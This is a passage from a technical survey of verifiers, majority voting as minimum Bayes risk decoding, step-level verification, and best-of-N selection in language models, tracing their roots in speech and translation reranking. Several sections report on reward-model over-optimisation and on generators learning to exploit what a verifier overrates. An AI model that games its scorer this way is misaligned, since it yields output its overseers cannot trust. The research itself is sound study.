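Of the total gain of 4.6 points, 2.6 came from a better generator, which had benefited from learning to rank, and the other 2 came from choosing among the candidates. Refreshing the examples also helped, as the full system reached only 83.1% without it.

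Ranking helped most with long calculations. Compared with the generator trained alone, it raised accuracy by 0.6 points for formulas with one operation and by 17.6 points, from 41.2% to 58.8%, for those with five. Few problems in the test set were that long, so the second figure is rough. But the pattern makes sense, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake that a ranker could catch.

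Cobbe and colleagues list three differences between their method and that of Shen and colleagues. Their method handles solutions written in sentences, which can express more than formulas and are easier for people to read. They tested how performance grows with the amount of data. They also used separate networks for the generator and the verifier. The two groups' results seem to conflict on this last point, since joint training helped Shen and colleagues while Cobbe and colleagues avoided it for fear of overfitting. The fear was reasonable in their case, because their method samples 100 varied solutions and performs worse when the generator trains for too long. Variety matters less with a beam search list of ten. Cobbe and colleagues did not test a combined model but wrote that one should be possible in principle.

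### The stated aim

Cobbe and colleagues intended the dataset to help researchers diagnose the failures of language models, and the verifier "to increase performance". They argue in the introduction that progress in mathematics requires methods that improve faster with scale. In the conclusion, they write that they expect verification to work well on harder mathematics and hope the dataset will lead to methods that scale even better.

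Neither the paper, including its appendices, nor OpenAI's announcement mentions alignment. The announcement calls producing correct arguments and recognising incorrect ones "key challenges in developing more general AI". Surge AI says it made the dataset for OpenAI's Reinforcement Learning team.

A few remarks in the paper touch on questions that also interest alignment researchers. Cobbe and colleagues wanted solutions in ordinary language partly because people can follow them, and hoped that the dataset would reveal something about language models' "internal monologues". They also say that the coloured token scores make it easier to see how the verifier reaches its decisions. They present these as advantages of the method and the data, not as the reason for the work, although some of the paper's twelve authors may have had other motives that they didn't write down.

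## Self-consistency: majority voting as minimum Bayes risk decoding

A few months after OpenAI's verifier paper, researchers at Google got large improvements without training a second model, by taking a vote instead. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, describe three steps:

1. Show a language model a few worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning before it answers. This is called chain-of-thought prompting.
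2. Sample many solutions to the new problem.
3. Read off the final answers and return the most frequent one.

Suppose that four of ten samples give the answer 18, three give 20 and three give 24. The method returns 18, because it picks the answer with the most votes, even if that is fewer than half of them.

For the arithmetic tests, Wang and colleagues reused eight worked examples from the paper that had introduced chain-of-thought prompting. They sampled 40 solutions per problem and averaged the results over ten runs. The table compares voting with a single greedy solution for two Google models, LaMDA (137 billion parameters) and PaLM (540 billion). SVAMP contains arithmetic word problems, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several facts. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

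| Test | LaMDA, greedy | LaMDA, vote | PaLM, greedy | PaLM, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 17.1 | 27.7 | 56.5 | 74.4 |
| SVAMP | 38.9 | 53.3 | 79.0 | 86.6 |
| StrategyQA | 65.4 | 67.8 | 75.3 | 81.6 |

Other ways of using the same computation did worse. On GSM8K, LaMDA scored 19.6% when the worked examples were put in ten different orders and the ten greedy answers were put to a vote, compared with 24.3% when voting on ten random samples. With a GPT-3 model, choosing the sample with the highest average log probability helped much less than voting.

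### Why the vote is an MBR decision

Bertsch and colleagues showed that self-consistency is a special case of MBR decoding. They maximise an expected gain, which is equivalent to minimising an expected error. Write ans(y) for the final answer of solution y, and define the gain as

G(y, y′) = 1 if ans(y) = ans(y′), and 0 otherwise.

With N samples y₁, …, y_N, the estimated gain of a candidate y′ is

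(1/N) × Σ G(yᵢ, y′), summed over all N samples.

Each sample adds 1 to the sum if its final answer matches that of y′ and 0 otherwise. The sum is therefore the number of votes for that answer, and the solutions with the highest estimated gain are those that reach the most common answer. In the example, solutions that reach 18 have an estimated gain of 0.4, and the others have 0.3.

Requiring the whole text to match would mean choosing the most probable output, which can give a different answer. Suppose answer A has a single solution with probability 0.2, while answer B has ten solutions with probability 0.04 each. The most probable solution leads to A, but B has a total probability of 0.4, twice that of A. Voting on final answers adds up the probabilities of all the solutions that lead to each answer.

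Wang and colleagues called this addition "marginalization over the reasoning paths" but did not link it to MBR decoding. Majority voting is exactly MBR decoding with the simplest kind of gain, which gives all-or-nothing credit for the final answer. With this gain, MBR decoding chooses the most probable answer. MBR decoding is more distinctive when the gain gives partial credit, as BLEU does for similar translations.

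### What the identity explains

Wang and colleagues found that voting worked better with random samples than with beam search outputs, and they emphasised the value of diverse reasoning. Bertsch and colleagues give a more specific reason, which also applies to translation: a vote count is a fair estimate of an answer's probability only if the votes come from random samples.

Bertsch and colleagues also note that the best sampling settings in Wang's tests were those closest to unmodified sampling, and suggest that unmodified sampling might do better still. On programming tasks, however, Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, found that accuracy dropped rapidly on two of their three tests as the temperature approached 1, the setting for unmodified sampling. They recommend temperatures below 0.5. Estimating the model's distribution accurately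 is of limited use if the distribution gives too much probability to bad programs.

Wang and colleagues found that weighting each vote by the model's probability for the whole solution worked significantly worse than counting votes. They suspected that these probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. The MBR view helps explain why weighting would count even perfect probabilities twice, since probable solutions already appear more often in the sample. In the example with A and B, the expected weight per sample is 0.2² = 0.04 for A and 10 × 0.04² = 0.016 for B, so the weighting favours A, the less probable answer.

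Jinnai and colleagues got better results in translation and other tasks by using model probabilities, but they removed duplicate samples first, which avoids the double counting. Removing duplicates wouldn't be enough for B to win in a sample of ten, though, because the sample would probably miss most of B's ten solutions.

When answers are too long to match exactly, a softer gain can replace the vote. In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2025) use learned embeddings to choose the response whose meaning agrees best with the others. On average, this did better than exact voting across six short-answer and five long-answer tests. Bertsch and colleagues observe that "self-consistency" has become a general name for MBR methods applied to large language models.

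### When the most common answer is wrong

More samples make the vote more likely to return the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.30 and one wrong answer has 0.45, a single sample is right 30% of the time, but the vote's accuracy falls towards zero with more samples. If the correct answer has 0.40 and two wrong ones have 0.30 each, the vote's accuracy rises towards 100%.

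Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting does harm on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, with 64 samples per question from two small models. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the questions that improved tended to improve by more than the others declined. A gain in average accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that voting will help on a given question.

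In Bahuguna's tests, voting only when a few trial samples disagreed had no benefit over always voting. Even on the questions where the samples agreed most, Qwen's most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time, and Llama's only 28.6%.

### What the identity leaves unexplained

MBR decoding takes the model's probabilities as given, so it can't explain why writing out the reasoning improves them. When Wang and colleagues replaced the sentences in LaMDA's worked examples with bare equations, accuracy on GSM8K without voting fell from 17.1% to 5.0%. Applying the same voting rule to forty samples raised accuracy to only 6.5% with equations, compared with 27.7% with sentences.

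The identity also does not explain why correct solutions should agree more than incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that there are many ways to go wrong and that they usually lead to different answers. How far this is true depends on the model and the test. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. For Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, they matched 38% of the time on MATH-500, a set of competition problems with open answers, and 65% of the time on GPQA Diamond, which has only three wrong options per question.

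Turning on the reasoning mode, in which the model writes a long chain of thought before answering, raised these figures to 51% and 77%. The same happened in all ten comparisons, which covered five tests and two sizes of Qwen3. The model was wrong less often with reasoning on, but when it was wrong, its samples were more likely to agree.

### Comparing programs by their outputs

Programs rarely have identical text, even when they do the same thing, so Shi and colleagues compared their outputs. Their method, MBR-Exec, samples programs from OpenAI's Codex model and runs them on test inputs. The loss between two programs is 0 if they give the same output on every input and 1 otherwise. A program that crashes counts as different from all the others. MBR-Exec selects the program with the lowest total loss and breaks ties by choosing the one to which Codex assigns the highest probability.

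The method needs inputs but not the correct outputs, which are often harder to obtain. In most experiments, Shi and colleagues used a single input per problem. The rule then amounts to a vote on the output, so it is very close to self-consistency, with the program in place of the reasoning.

On Spider, a test that asks for database queries, MBR-Exec raised accuracy from 48.5% for single samples to 63.6% with 25 samples. Part of this gain came from avoiding programs that don't run. Shi and colleagues did even better on Spider with a simpler method, which discarded those programs and chose the most probable of the rest. For commands they couldn't run safely, they measured similarity with BLEU instead, as translation researchers had.

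Shi and colleagues mentioned MBR decoding by name and cited its use in speech recognition by Goel and Byrne and in translation by Kumar and Byrne. They also cited Wang and colleagues' self-consistency paper, which had appeared a month earlier, but discussed it under prompting rather than MBR decoding. In a later version of that paper, Wang and colleagues list MBR decoding among other decoding strategies but do not say that self-consistency is an example of it. Bertsch and colleagues made that connection in 2023.

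### Votes weighted by a verifier

A plain vote treats a careful solution and a careless one alike. Li, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, weighted each vote by a verifier's estimate that the solution is correct, and returned the answer with the highest total. In the example with ten samples, suppose the verifier gives each solution the following score:

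| Answer | Votes | Score of each solution | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | **4** | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.6 | **1.8** |
| 24 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The plain vote picks 18, but the weighted vote picks 20. Choosing the single highest-scoring solution would also give 20. If the three solutions that reach 24 instead scored 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, choosing the highest-scoring solution would give 24, but the weighted vote would still pick 20 because the totals would stay the same. The weighted vote is therefore less sensitive to one overrated solution.

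This rule also fits the MBR formula if the samples have unequal weights. Dividing the totals by their sum, 3.5, gives probabilities of about 0.23 for 18, 0.51 for 20 and 0.26 for 24. Li and colleagues built on Wang's vote and OpenAI's verifier. They did not present the rule as MBR decoding, and their account of related work doesn't mention it.

Their verifier was a small network called DeBERTa, trained on solutions to 1,000 problems and labelled, like OpenAI's, by the final answer. They sampled 100 solutions per problem, 20 for each of five different prompts. The percentages of GSM8K problems solved with three OpenAI models were:

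| Generator | Plain vote | Highest verifier score | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 21.3 | 27.0 | 30.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | 61.3 | 62.7 | 68.9 |
| code-davinci-002 | 80.0 | 65.9 | 82.3 |

With the strongest generator, relying on the verifier alone was much worse than plain voting. The correct answer was usually the most common one, and choosing a single solution ignores how often each answer appears. The opposite happened on CLUTRR, a test of reasoning about family relationships, where a plain vote with the same generator scored 43.8% and the verifier scored 95.9% with or without voting. Unlike plain voting, a trained scorer can correct mistakes that most of the samples share.

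Adding up the scores may not be the best way to weight votes. *Group Decisions based on Confidence Weighted Majority Voting* (2020) describes a rule from the 1980s for independent voters who choose between two options. A voter with probability p of being right gets the weight log(p / (1 − p)). This weight is zero at p = 0.5 and negative below it, so a vote from someone who is usually wrong counts against the answer they chose. But under Li's rule, ten solutions scored at 0.1 outweigh one scored at 0.9. The 1980s rule doesn't carry over directly, because math problems have more than two possible answers and one model's samples often share the same mistakes.

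### Voting in 2025 and 2026

Voting is still a standard method and a common baseline for newer ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) teaches it with the PaLM result from 2022 and states that returns diminish at about 40 samples. *Batch-of-Thought* (2026) states that voting usually requires 10 to 40 samples. In its test with three samples, voting lowered accuracy on GPQA by 2.5 points. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (2025) recommends voting where a reward model would be unreliable or take too much computation.

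Self-consistency has less room to improve stronger models. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, reports that 15 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on MATH-500 from 98% to 99.6%, using about 15 times as many tokens. Loo considers the extra sampling wasteful, although it removed four fifths of the errors. The improvement is at most eight problems, and a second model picked the most consistent answer instead of counting votes.

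Althoubi's results show why raw gains can mislead. On MATH-500, majority voting over eight samples raised accuracy by 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 points for others. But the reasoning models had much less room to improve, and both groups achieved about a quarter of the gain still possible. Reasoning makes wrong answers match more often, but it leaves fewer problems on which the vote is in doubt.

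Some newer systems weight votes by the model's own confidence, so they don't need a verifier. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) tests this with 512 samples per problem, and also tries discarding the least confident solutions before the vote. Confidence during the first tenth of a solution helped little, since the model mostly restates the problem and plans there.

Althoubi compared seven confidence-weighted methods with a plain vote on eight models and five tests, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better. Each vote had only eight samples, so the result may not apply to votes with hundreds. But the confidence signals were unreliable. In Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the final answer suggested that the answer was right when the reasoning mode was off, but wrong when it was on.

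## What verifiers after 2021 added

OpenAI labeled the training solutions for its 2021 verifier by their final answers alone, so some solutions with faulty reasoning counted as correct. Other researchers soon tested whether labeling each step would work better.

### Judging single steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared two kinds of verifier on GSM8K. After each step, an outcome verifier predicts whether the solution will reach the right answer, while a process verifier predicts whether the steps so far are correct. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions to provide training data for the process verifier. The researchers then sampled 96 solutions per test problem and chose an answer by a vote weighted by the verifier's scores, as Li and colleagues had done.

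| Method | Wrong final answers (%) | Right answers with faulty reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Outcome verifier | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Process verifier | 14.1 | 3.5 |

The two verifiers did about equally well. The second column is also very noisy, because annotators often disagreed. The outcome verifier's 4.4% becomes 0.6% if two annotators have to find a mistake and 8.3% if one is enough. More surprisingly, the outcome verifier's predictions matched the human step labels better than they matched the final-answer labels it had learned from. (The paper also notes that majority voting resembles MBR decoding, a year before Bertsch and colleagues worked out the connection.)

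OpenAI tried the idea on a much larger scale. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 step labels for solutions to the MATH competition problems and trained a version of GPT-4 on them. They multiplied the step probabilities to score each solution by the probability that every step is correct. This slightly favours short solutions. If each step has a probability of 0.97, ten steps score 0.74 and thirty score 0.40. Using the lowest step probability instead avoids this bias, but the results were almost the same.

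The process verifier solved 78.2% of 500 test problems when choosing from 1,860 candidates per problem. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidates each, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome verifier and 61.3% for a majority vote.

These two verifiers were trained on different solutions. Annotators had mostly seen wrong solutions that the current process verifier rated highly, since those reveal the most about its faults. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large process verifier replaced the annotators and only the type of label varied. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues suggest that DeepMind's two verifiers had tied because DeepMind collected so few step labels.

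Beam search already scored unfinished outputs, but it uses those scores to guide generation, whereas Lightman's verifier only grades finished solutions. When Uesato and colleagues tried choosing the best candidate after each step, the error rate rose by one to two points. Yee and colleagues had run into a similar problem in translation, where their reverse model needed most of a sentence to score it accurately. The closest precedent for the labels is the translation metrics trained on errors that experts had marked.

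Labeling steps by hand takes a lot of work, so later methods generate the labels automatically. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes Math-Shepherd, which has the generator continue from each step several times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. Much like OpenAI's token scores in 2021, this measures the chance of success rather than whether the step is correct. The paper uses eight continuations per step, which gives only a rough estimate. If 10% of continuations from a step succeed on average, all eight will fail 43% of the time.

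DeepMind and OpenAI also gave safety reasons for judging steps, which the 2021 verifier paper had not done. They argued that rewarding only outcomes can teach a model to get good results in ways people can't follow or wouldn't approve of.

### Verifiers that write before they judge

The verifiers above output only scores. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained theirs to answer a question in words. The prompt contains the problem x, a solution y and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the score is the probability of "Yes". This alone did about as well as an ordinary verifier, or slightly better. The larger gain came from having the model write out a check of the solution first. One check may contain mistakes, so the program samples K of them and averages the results:

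score = (1/K) × Σ P("Yes" | x, y, checkₖ)

K was usually 32. In one test problem, two streaming services normally cost $10 each, and a bundle saves 20%. The candidate solution charged $8 for the pair instead of $16. An ordinary verifier gave this wrong answer a score of 0.999, while the generative verifier calculated the price itself and gave it 0.0015.

Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the checks used for training. For each check, it was given another solution with the right answer, and the researchers kept only the checks that reached the right verdict. They then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on these checks. By choosing among Gemini's solutions to GSM8K problems, this model raised accuracy from 73% to 93.4%.

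The improvement over an ordinary verifier was smaller. On college mathematics questions, which neither verifier had trained on, a single solution was right 47.6% of the time. Choosing among 32 solutions raised accuracy to 53.0% with an ordinary verifier and 56.1% with the generative one, which generated 1,024 checks per question.

Some older rerankers, such as SRI's 1994 system, also analysed a candidate before scoring it. SRI's system used a grammar that fixed in advance what the analysis could contain, so it could not have detected that a price calculation overlooked the word "each". A generative verifier can write any argument, including its own complete solution.

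Newer verifiers build on this design. *ScalePRM* (2025) combines it with step labels, so that the verifier writes a justification before its verdict on each step. *AgentV-RL* (2026) trains verifiers by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. On a 500-problem subset of MATH, the accuracy of its best verifier, built on a model with 4 billion parameters, rose from 73.8% with 32 candidates to 79.0% with 128.

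### Coverage keeps rising, selection doesn't

Brown and colleagues took the length of the list much further, with 10,000 solutions per problem. To estimate coverage for a shorter list of k, they counted the correct solutions among all N samples (call this C) and worked out how often a random choice of k would miss all of them:

coverage at k = 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k), averaged over problems

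If 2 of 10 solutions are correct, for example, a random set of three contains at least one of them 53% of the time. Measured this way, coverage c often followed a simple curve,

c ≈ exp(a × kᵇ)

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. As k grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and coverage approaches 100%.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of 128 MATH problems with 100 samples per problem, and for 98.44% with 10,000. The researchers also tried three ways of choosing an answer: a majority vote, a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%. A vote can't benefit from a correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples. The reward model could in principle have selected such answers, but it failed to identify them.

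The program checks only the final answer, so lucky guesses could inflate coverage, much as lucky matches in wording seem to have inflated the translation oracle in 2003. Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions with correct final answers and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them. Even on problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were sound, and three of the other four were for a problem whose official answer was wrong. Coverage therefore seems more trustworthy than the translation oracle, at least for this model. Much weaker models may guess more. Nobody checked the reasoning of a model with 160 million parameters whose coverage on MATH rose from 0.27% to 57%.

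### A formula for over-optimisation

Reranking in translation had already raised metric scores without matching gains in quality, and OpenAI's verifier had performed worse beyond 400 samples. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this kind of decline precisely enough to predict it. They needed far more ratings than people could provide, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of outputs, then selected outputs with a proxy and graded them with the gold model.

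They expressed the strength of selection as a distance d between the generator's ordinary outputs and the selected ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For best-of-N it depends only on N:

d = √(log N − (N − 1)/N)

The average gold score, measured from the generator's ordinary level, then follows

R = d × (α − β × d)

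The coefficient α describes how quickly selection helps at first, and β how quickly the proxy's faults catch up. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives:

| N | d | True quality R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten samples, and the decline is slow because d grows slowly with N. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data with up to 1,000 samples, and it still fit when they tested it with 60,000. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better results. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its quality peaked at almost the same d.

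The decline must come from something other than random error in the proxy, such as a tendency to badly overrate some rare outputs. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. On average, half of any gain in the proxy's score is then real, so selection is less effective than it looks, but true quality never falls.

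The gold model is imperfect, and the experiment can't show how people would have rated the outputs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same kind of set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Its formula also accounts for how much preference data the proxy had, and explains 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

### When best-of-N must fail

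Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derived limits that hold for any generator and reward model. Let regret be the difference in true reward between a good way of answering and best-of-N, on a scale from 0 to 1. Up to constant factors, and once N is large enough,

regret ≤ C × log(1/ε) / N + √(N × ε²)

C measures how rare good responses are (if they make up 1% of the generator's output, C is about 100), and ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the generator's outputs. As N grows, the first term shrinks because the list is more likely to contain a good response, while the second grows because the list is also more likely to contain one that the reward model overrates.

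To see where the second term comes from, suppose that one output in N is bad and the reward model overrates it by Δ. Because these outputs are rare, they add only Δ²/N to the mean squared error. If they account for all of that error, ε², then Δ = √(N × ε²), which is the second term. But a list of N samples includes at least one of these outputs about 63% of the time, and best-of-N will then probably choose it.

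Huang and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, regret does grow with N as the bound allows. Even the best choice of N then leaves a regret of about ε^(2/3), while the best possible method reaches about ε. If ε is 0.001, these regrets are about 0.01 and 0.001.

They also propose a more cautious rule, which achieves the better rate. Instead of always returning the top candidate, the program picks one at random, with weights of

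w = max(0, (reward − λ)/β)

Here β sets how cautious the rule is, and the program chooses λ so that the average weight is 1. Because the weights are limited, a single overrated response can't take nearly all the probability. For a fixed β, the guarantee doesn't get worse as the list grows. In an experiment on GSM8K, best-of-N first improved and then declined, while this rule kept its gains. OpenAI had earlier used a simpler protection against a single overrated candidate, a vote among the top few solutions.

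### Training the generator against the scorer

A developer can also use the scorer to train the generator, so that good outputs become more likely in the first place. Speech and translation researchers had done this with error measures. Their objectives and the newer ones have the same basic form:

J = Σ P(y | x) × s(x, y), summed over candidates y

P is the generator's probability for candidate y, s is the candidate's score, and training adjusts the generator to raise J, the expected score. If only the listed candidates compete for probability, raising the log score of candidate y changes J at the rate

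P(y | x) × (s(x, y) − J)

Training therefore promotes candidates that score above the current average and demotes those below it. If three translations have scores of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5 and probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the probability-weighted average is 0.5, and the rates are +0.10, −0.10 and 0.

Povey and Woodland used such an objective for speech in *Minimum Phone Error and I-Smoothing for Improved Discriminative Training* (2002). Their candidates were the sentences in a lattice, and the score counted correctly recognised phones (speech sounds). On telephone conversations, the word error rate fell from 45.6% with ordinary training to 40.8%.

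Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015) did the same for neural translation in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, building directly on the work of Och and of Smith and Eisner. Like MBR decoding, their method minimised the expected loss, but it did so by changing the model instead of choosing among its outputs. For each sentence, they sampled up to 100 translations and scored them with a version of BLEU. Chinese-to-English scores rose by up to 7.2 points over ordinary training, while English-to-French and English-to-German scores rose by only about 1.5 points.

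At DeepMind, Uesato and colleagues used a simpler procedure with their verifiers. They sampled 96 solutions to each training problem from the generator, selected the best with the outcome verifier, and trained the generator on the selected solutions. After several rounds, with the verifier still choosing the final answers, the test error rate fell from 14.8% to 12.7%.

Povey, Woodland and Shen scored each candidate by comparing it with a known correct answer. The main difference with verifiers is that they have to predict correctness without one, so the generator can learn to produce whatever the verifier overrates. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that this happens with step verifiers. Translation researchers met the same problem when they replaced BLEU with a learned metric, as the title of *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) suggests. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) gives a generative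 verifier the reference answer to compare with, which is closer to the older methods.

Maximising a score without limit can make a model worse, even when the score is based on the correct answer. In one of Povey and Woodland's experiments, training on 68 hours of speech raised the training objective from 0.66 to 0.80, but the word error rate on new speech worsened from 46.6% to 50.7% because the model overfitted. Povey and Woodland fixed this by mixing in statistics from ordinary training, which brought the error rate down to 43.1%. For a similar reason, developers of language models often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, that penalty had about the same effect on true quality as stopping the training early.

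### Whether a separate verifier still helps

Models trained to reason already check some of their own work, so a separate verifier might add little. But Althoubi found that these models' wrong answers agree with each other more often, which voting can't correct.

*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a small reasoning model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to read several candidates and choose one. The trained model consistently beat majority voting and in several cases did better than much larger models. The gains were more reliable in mathematics than in programming. The leading models of 2026 are far larger, so they may benefit less from this training.

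How much a verifier helps also depends on how often the generator is right. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tests a verifier on problems for which some but not all of 32 samples are correct. On Countdown, a number puzzle, the verifier reduced selection errors from 24.7% to 3.1%. On GSM8K, it was only slightly more accurate than the vote overall, at 76.5% to 75.4%. When most samples were correct, the vote was right 99.7% of the time and the verifier 92.7%. When correct samples were in the minority, the vote was right only 19.3% of the time, and the overall figures imply that the verifier was right nearly 40% of the time.

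A verifier can also be accurate on average and still choose no better than a vote. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) trains a small model to imitate an exact checker that scores answers to questions about cause and effect from 0 to 6. The model's scores were typically off by 0.83, which was enough to change the order of the best candidates. It did no better than voting, while the exact checker scored 2.8 points higher on the same lists.

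A verifier that beats the vote may do so by solving the problem itself, as the generative verifier did with the streaming bundle. The developer might then do just as well by using the verifier to generate the answer. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates selecting from solving for questions about videos by comparing five verifiers on the same candidates. The weakest verifier gained the most from seeing the candidates, but weak verifiers also tended to choose an answer by its position instead of by the video. Some of the gains did come from selection. On one test, a verifier built on a different model from the generator beat the vote by 7.94 points.

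## Which ideas were inherited, reinvented or new

Speech and translation researchers had used most parts of OpenAI's verifier for years before 2021, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI's researchers took them from the earlier work or found them independently. Here, an idea is inherited if it has a traceable link to the earlier work, reinvented if people found it again without one, and new if reranking has no close precedent for it.

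The evidence for whether an idea was inherited or reinvented consists of citations, shared people and identical mathematics. A citation shows that researchers knew a paper, but they may have cited it for something other than the idea in question. A missing citation may mean that they didn't know the earlier work, or that they thought the idea too familiar to need a source. Someone who worked in both fields could have brought an idea from one to the other, but may have had no part in the decision to use it. If two methods are mathematically identical, results about one also hold for the other, but this doesn't show how the second group arrived at its method, because two groups can easily find the same simple formula independently.

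Some ideas were clearly inherited. Kumar and Byrne themselves took MBR decoding from speech to translation, and Lee and colleagues named the 2004 translation rerankers as their inspiration.

### What the researchers cited

The verifier paper by Cobbe and colleagues has 29 references, none of them about reranking in speech recognition or translation. The oldest are from 2014 and include the translation paper by Sutskever and colleagues, which reports an experiment on rescoring lists of 1,000 candidates. But Cobbe and colleagues cite that paper only as the source of a type of network that others had used on mathematics problems.

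Shen and colleagues, who generated and ranked equations in 2021, cite much older work, including a 1964 program that solved word problems, but they discuss only mathematics problems and pretrained language models. The closest precedent they describe is a 2015 system by Roy and Roth, which built up candidate expressions piece by piece and used a trained scoring function to guide the search. They close by proposing to try generation and ranking on summarisation and translation, where reranking was already standard. The last author, Qun Liu, had worked on machine translation for years, so they may have known this and meant only their own version, in which one network learns both to generate and to rank.

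In their storytelling paper, Nichols and colleagues cite a 2003 translation paper for beam search but no work on reranking. They preferred a ranker partly because it scores "full text utterances rather than incomplete text fragments". BBN had earlier used N-best lists for much the same reason.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of summaries. In some experiments, they used it for best-of-N sampling. They name "learning to rank", the research behind the ordering of search results, as a predecessor of the reward model, and cite work on it going back to 1989. Their 73 references also include translation papers, on human feedback and on training towards BLEU, and a 1977 report on speech understanding, cited for beam search. Judging by their titles, none of the references is about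 N-best reranking.

In the revised version of the self-consistency paper, Wang and colleagues call reranking a "common approach", but every example they give is from 2020 or later. Bertsch and colleagues count self-consistency among the methods that "do not reference MBR", which is too strong for the revised version because it names MBR decoding.

Several of these papers cite people who had worked on reranking, but for something else:

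| Citing paper | Researcher cited | Reason for the citation | The researcher's work on choosing among candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | Ilya Sutskever | Networks used for mathematics problems | Rescoring 1,000 translations per sentence, in the cited paper |
| Nichols and colleagues | Hermann Ney | Beam search in translation | Minimising expected word errors over lists of 10,000 transcripts |
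| Stiennon and colleagues | Franz Och | ROUGE, an automatic measure of summary quality | The 2003 Johns Hopkins workshop |
| Wang and colleagues | Michael Collins | A set of yes-or-no questions | Reranking parse trees |
| Wang and colleagues | Dan Jurafsky | The lack of variety in beam search outputs | Reranking translations with a reverse model, in the cited paper |

These are prominent researchers, so a long reference list will include some of them by chance. The overlap makes it more likely that at least one of these groups had come across reranking, but it isn't evidence of inheritance.

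Cobbe and colleagues didn't cite a speech paper from 1991, but that is weak evidence about whether they knew the idea. They didn't cite Stiennon and colleagues either, who had published a best-of-N experiment a year earlier at the same company, OpenAI. They almost certainly knew of that experiment. They thank Alec Radford, one of Stiennon's coauthors, and later in 2021 six of them helped write a paper that openly builds on Stiennon's method. That paper, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), describes a model trained to answer questions by browsing the web, and uses best-of-N sampling with up to 64 answers.

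### Why older work disappears from reference lists

The missing citations also fit a wider pattern. Bertsch and colleagues summarise two studies of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. In 2020, Bollmann and Elliott found that the average age of cited papers had fallen significantly between 2010 and 2019. In 2023, Singh and colleagues extended the analysis to the whole archive. They found that the share of citations going to papers published more than ten years before the citing paper rose briefly in the mid-2010s, then fell to a record low in 2021. They call this "citational amnesia" and suggest that the shift to neural networks and the growth of new research areas may have contributed.

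By that definition, the verifier paper, also from 2021, cites no older papers. But Stiennon and colleagues cite quite a few, so individual groups don't always follow the general trend.

Bertsch and colleagues suggest another cause, which they call terminology drift: researchers keep using a method but give it a new name. They measured the share of Anthology papers that mention MBR by name in each year from 2000 to 2022. They put the peak around 2009 in their text but in the mid-2010s in the caption of their graph. Either way, the share had been falling for years when self-consistency appeared in 2022. The count misses papers that used the same method under another name.

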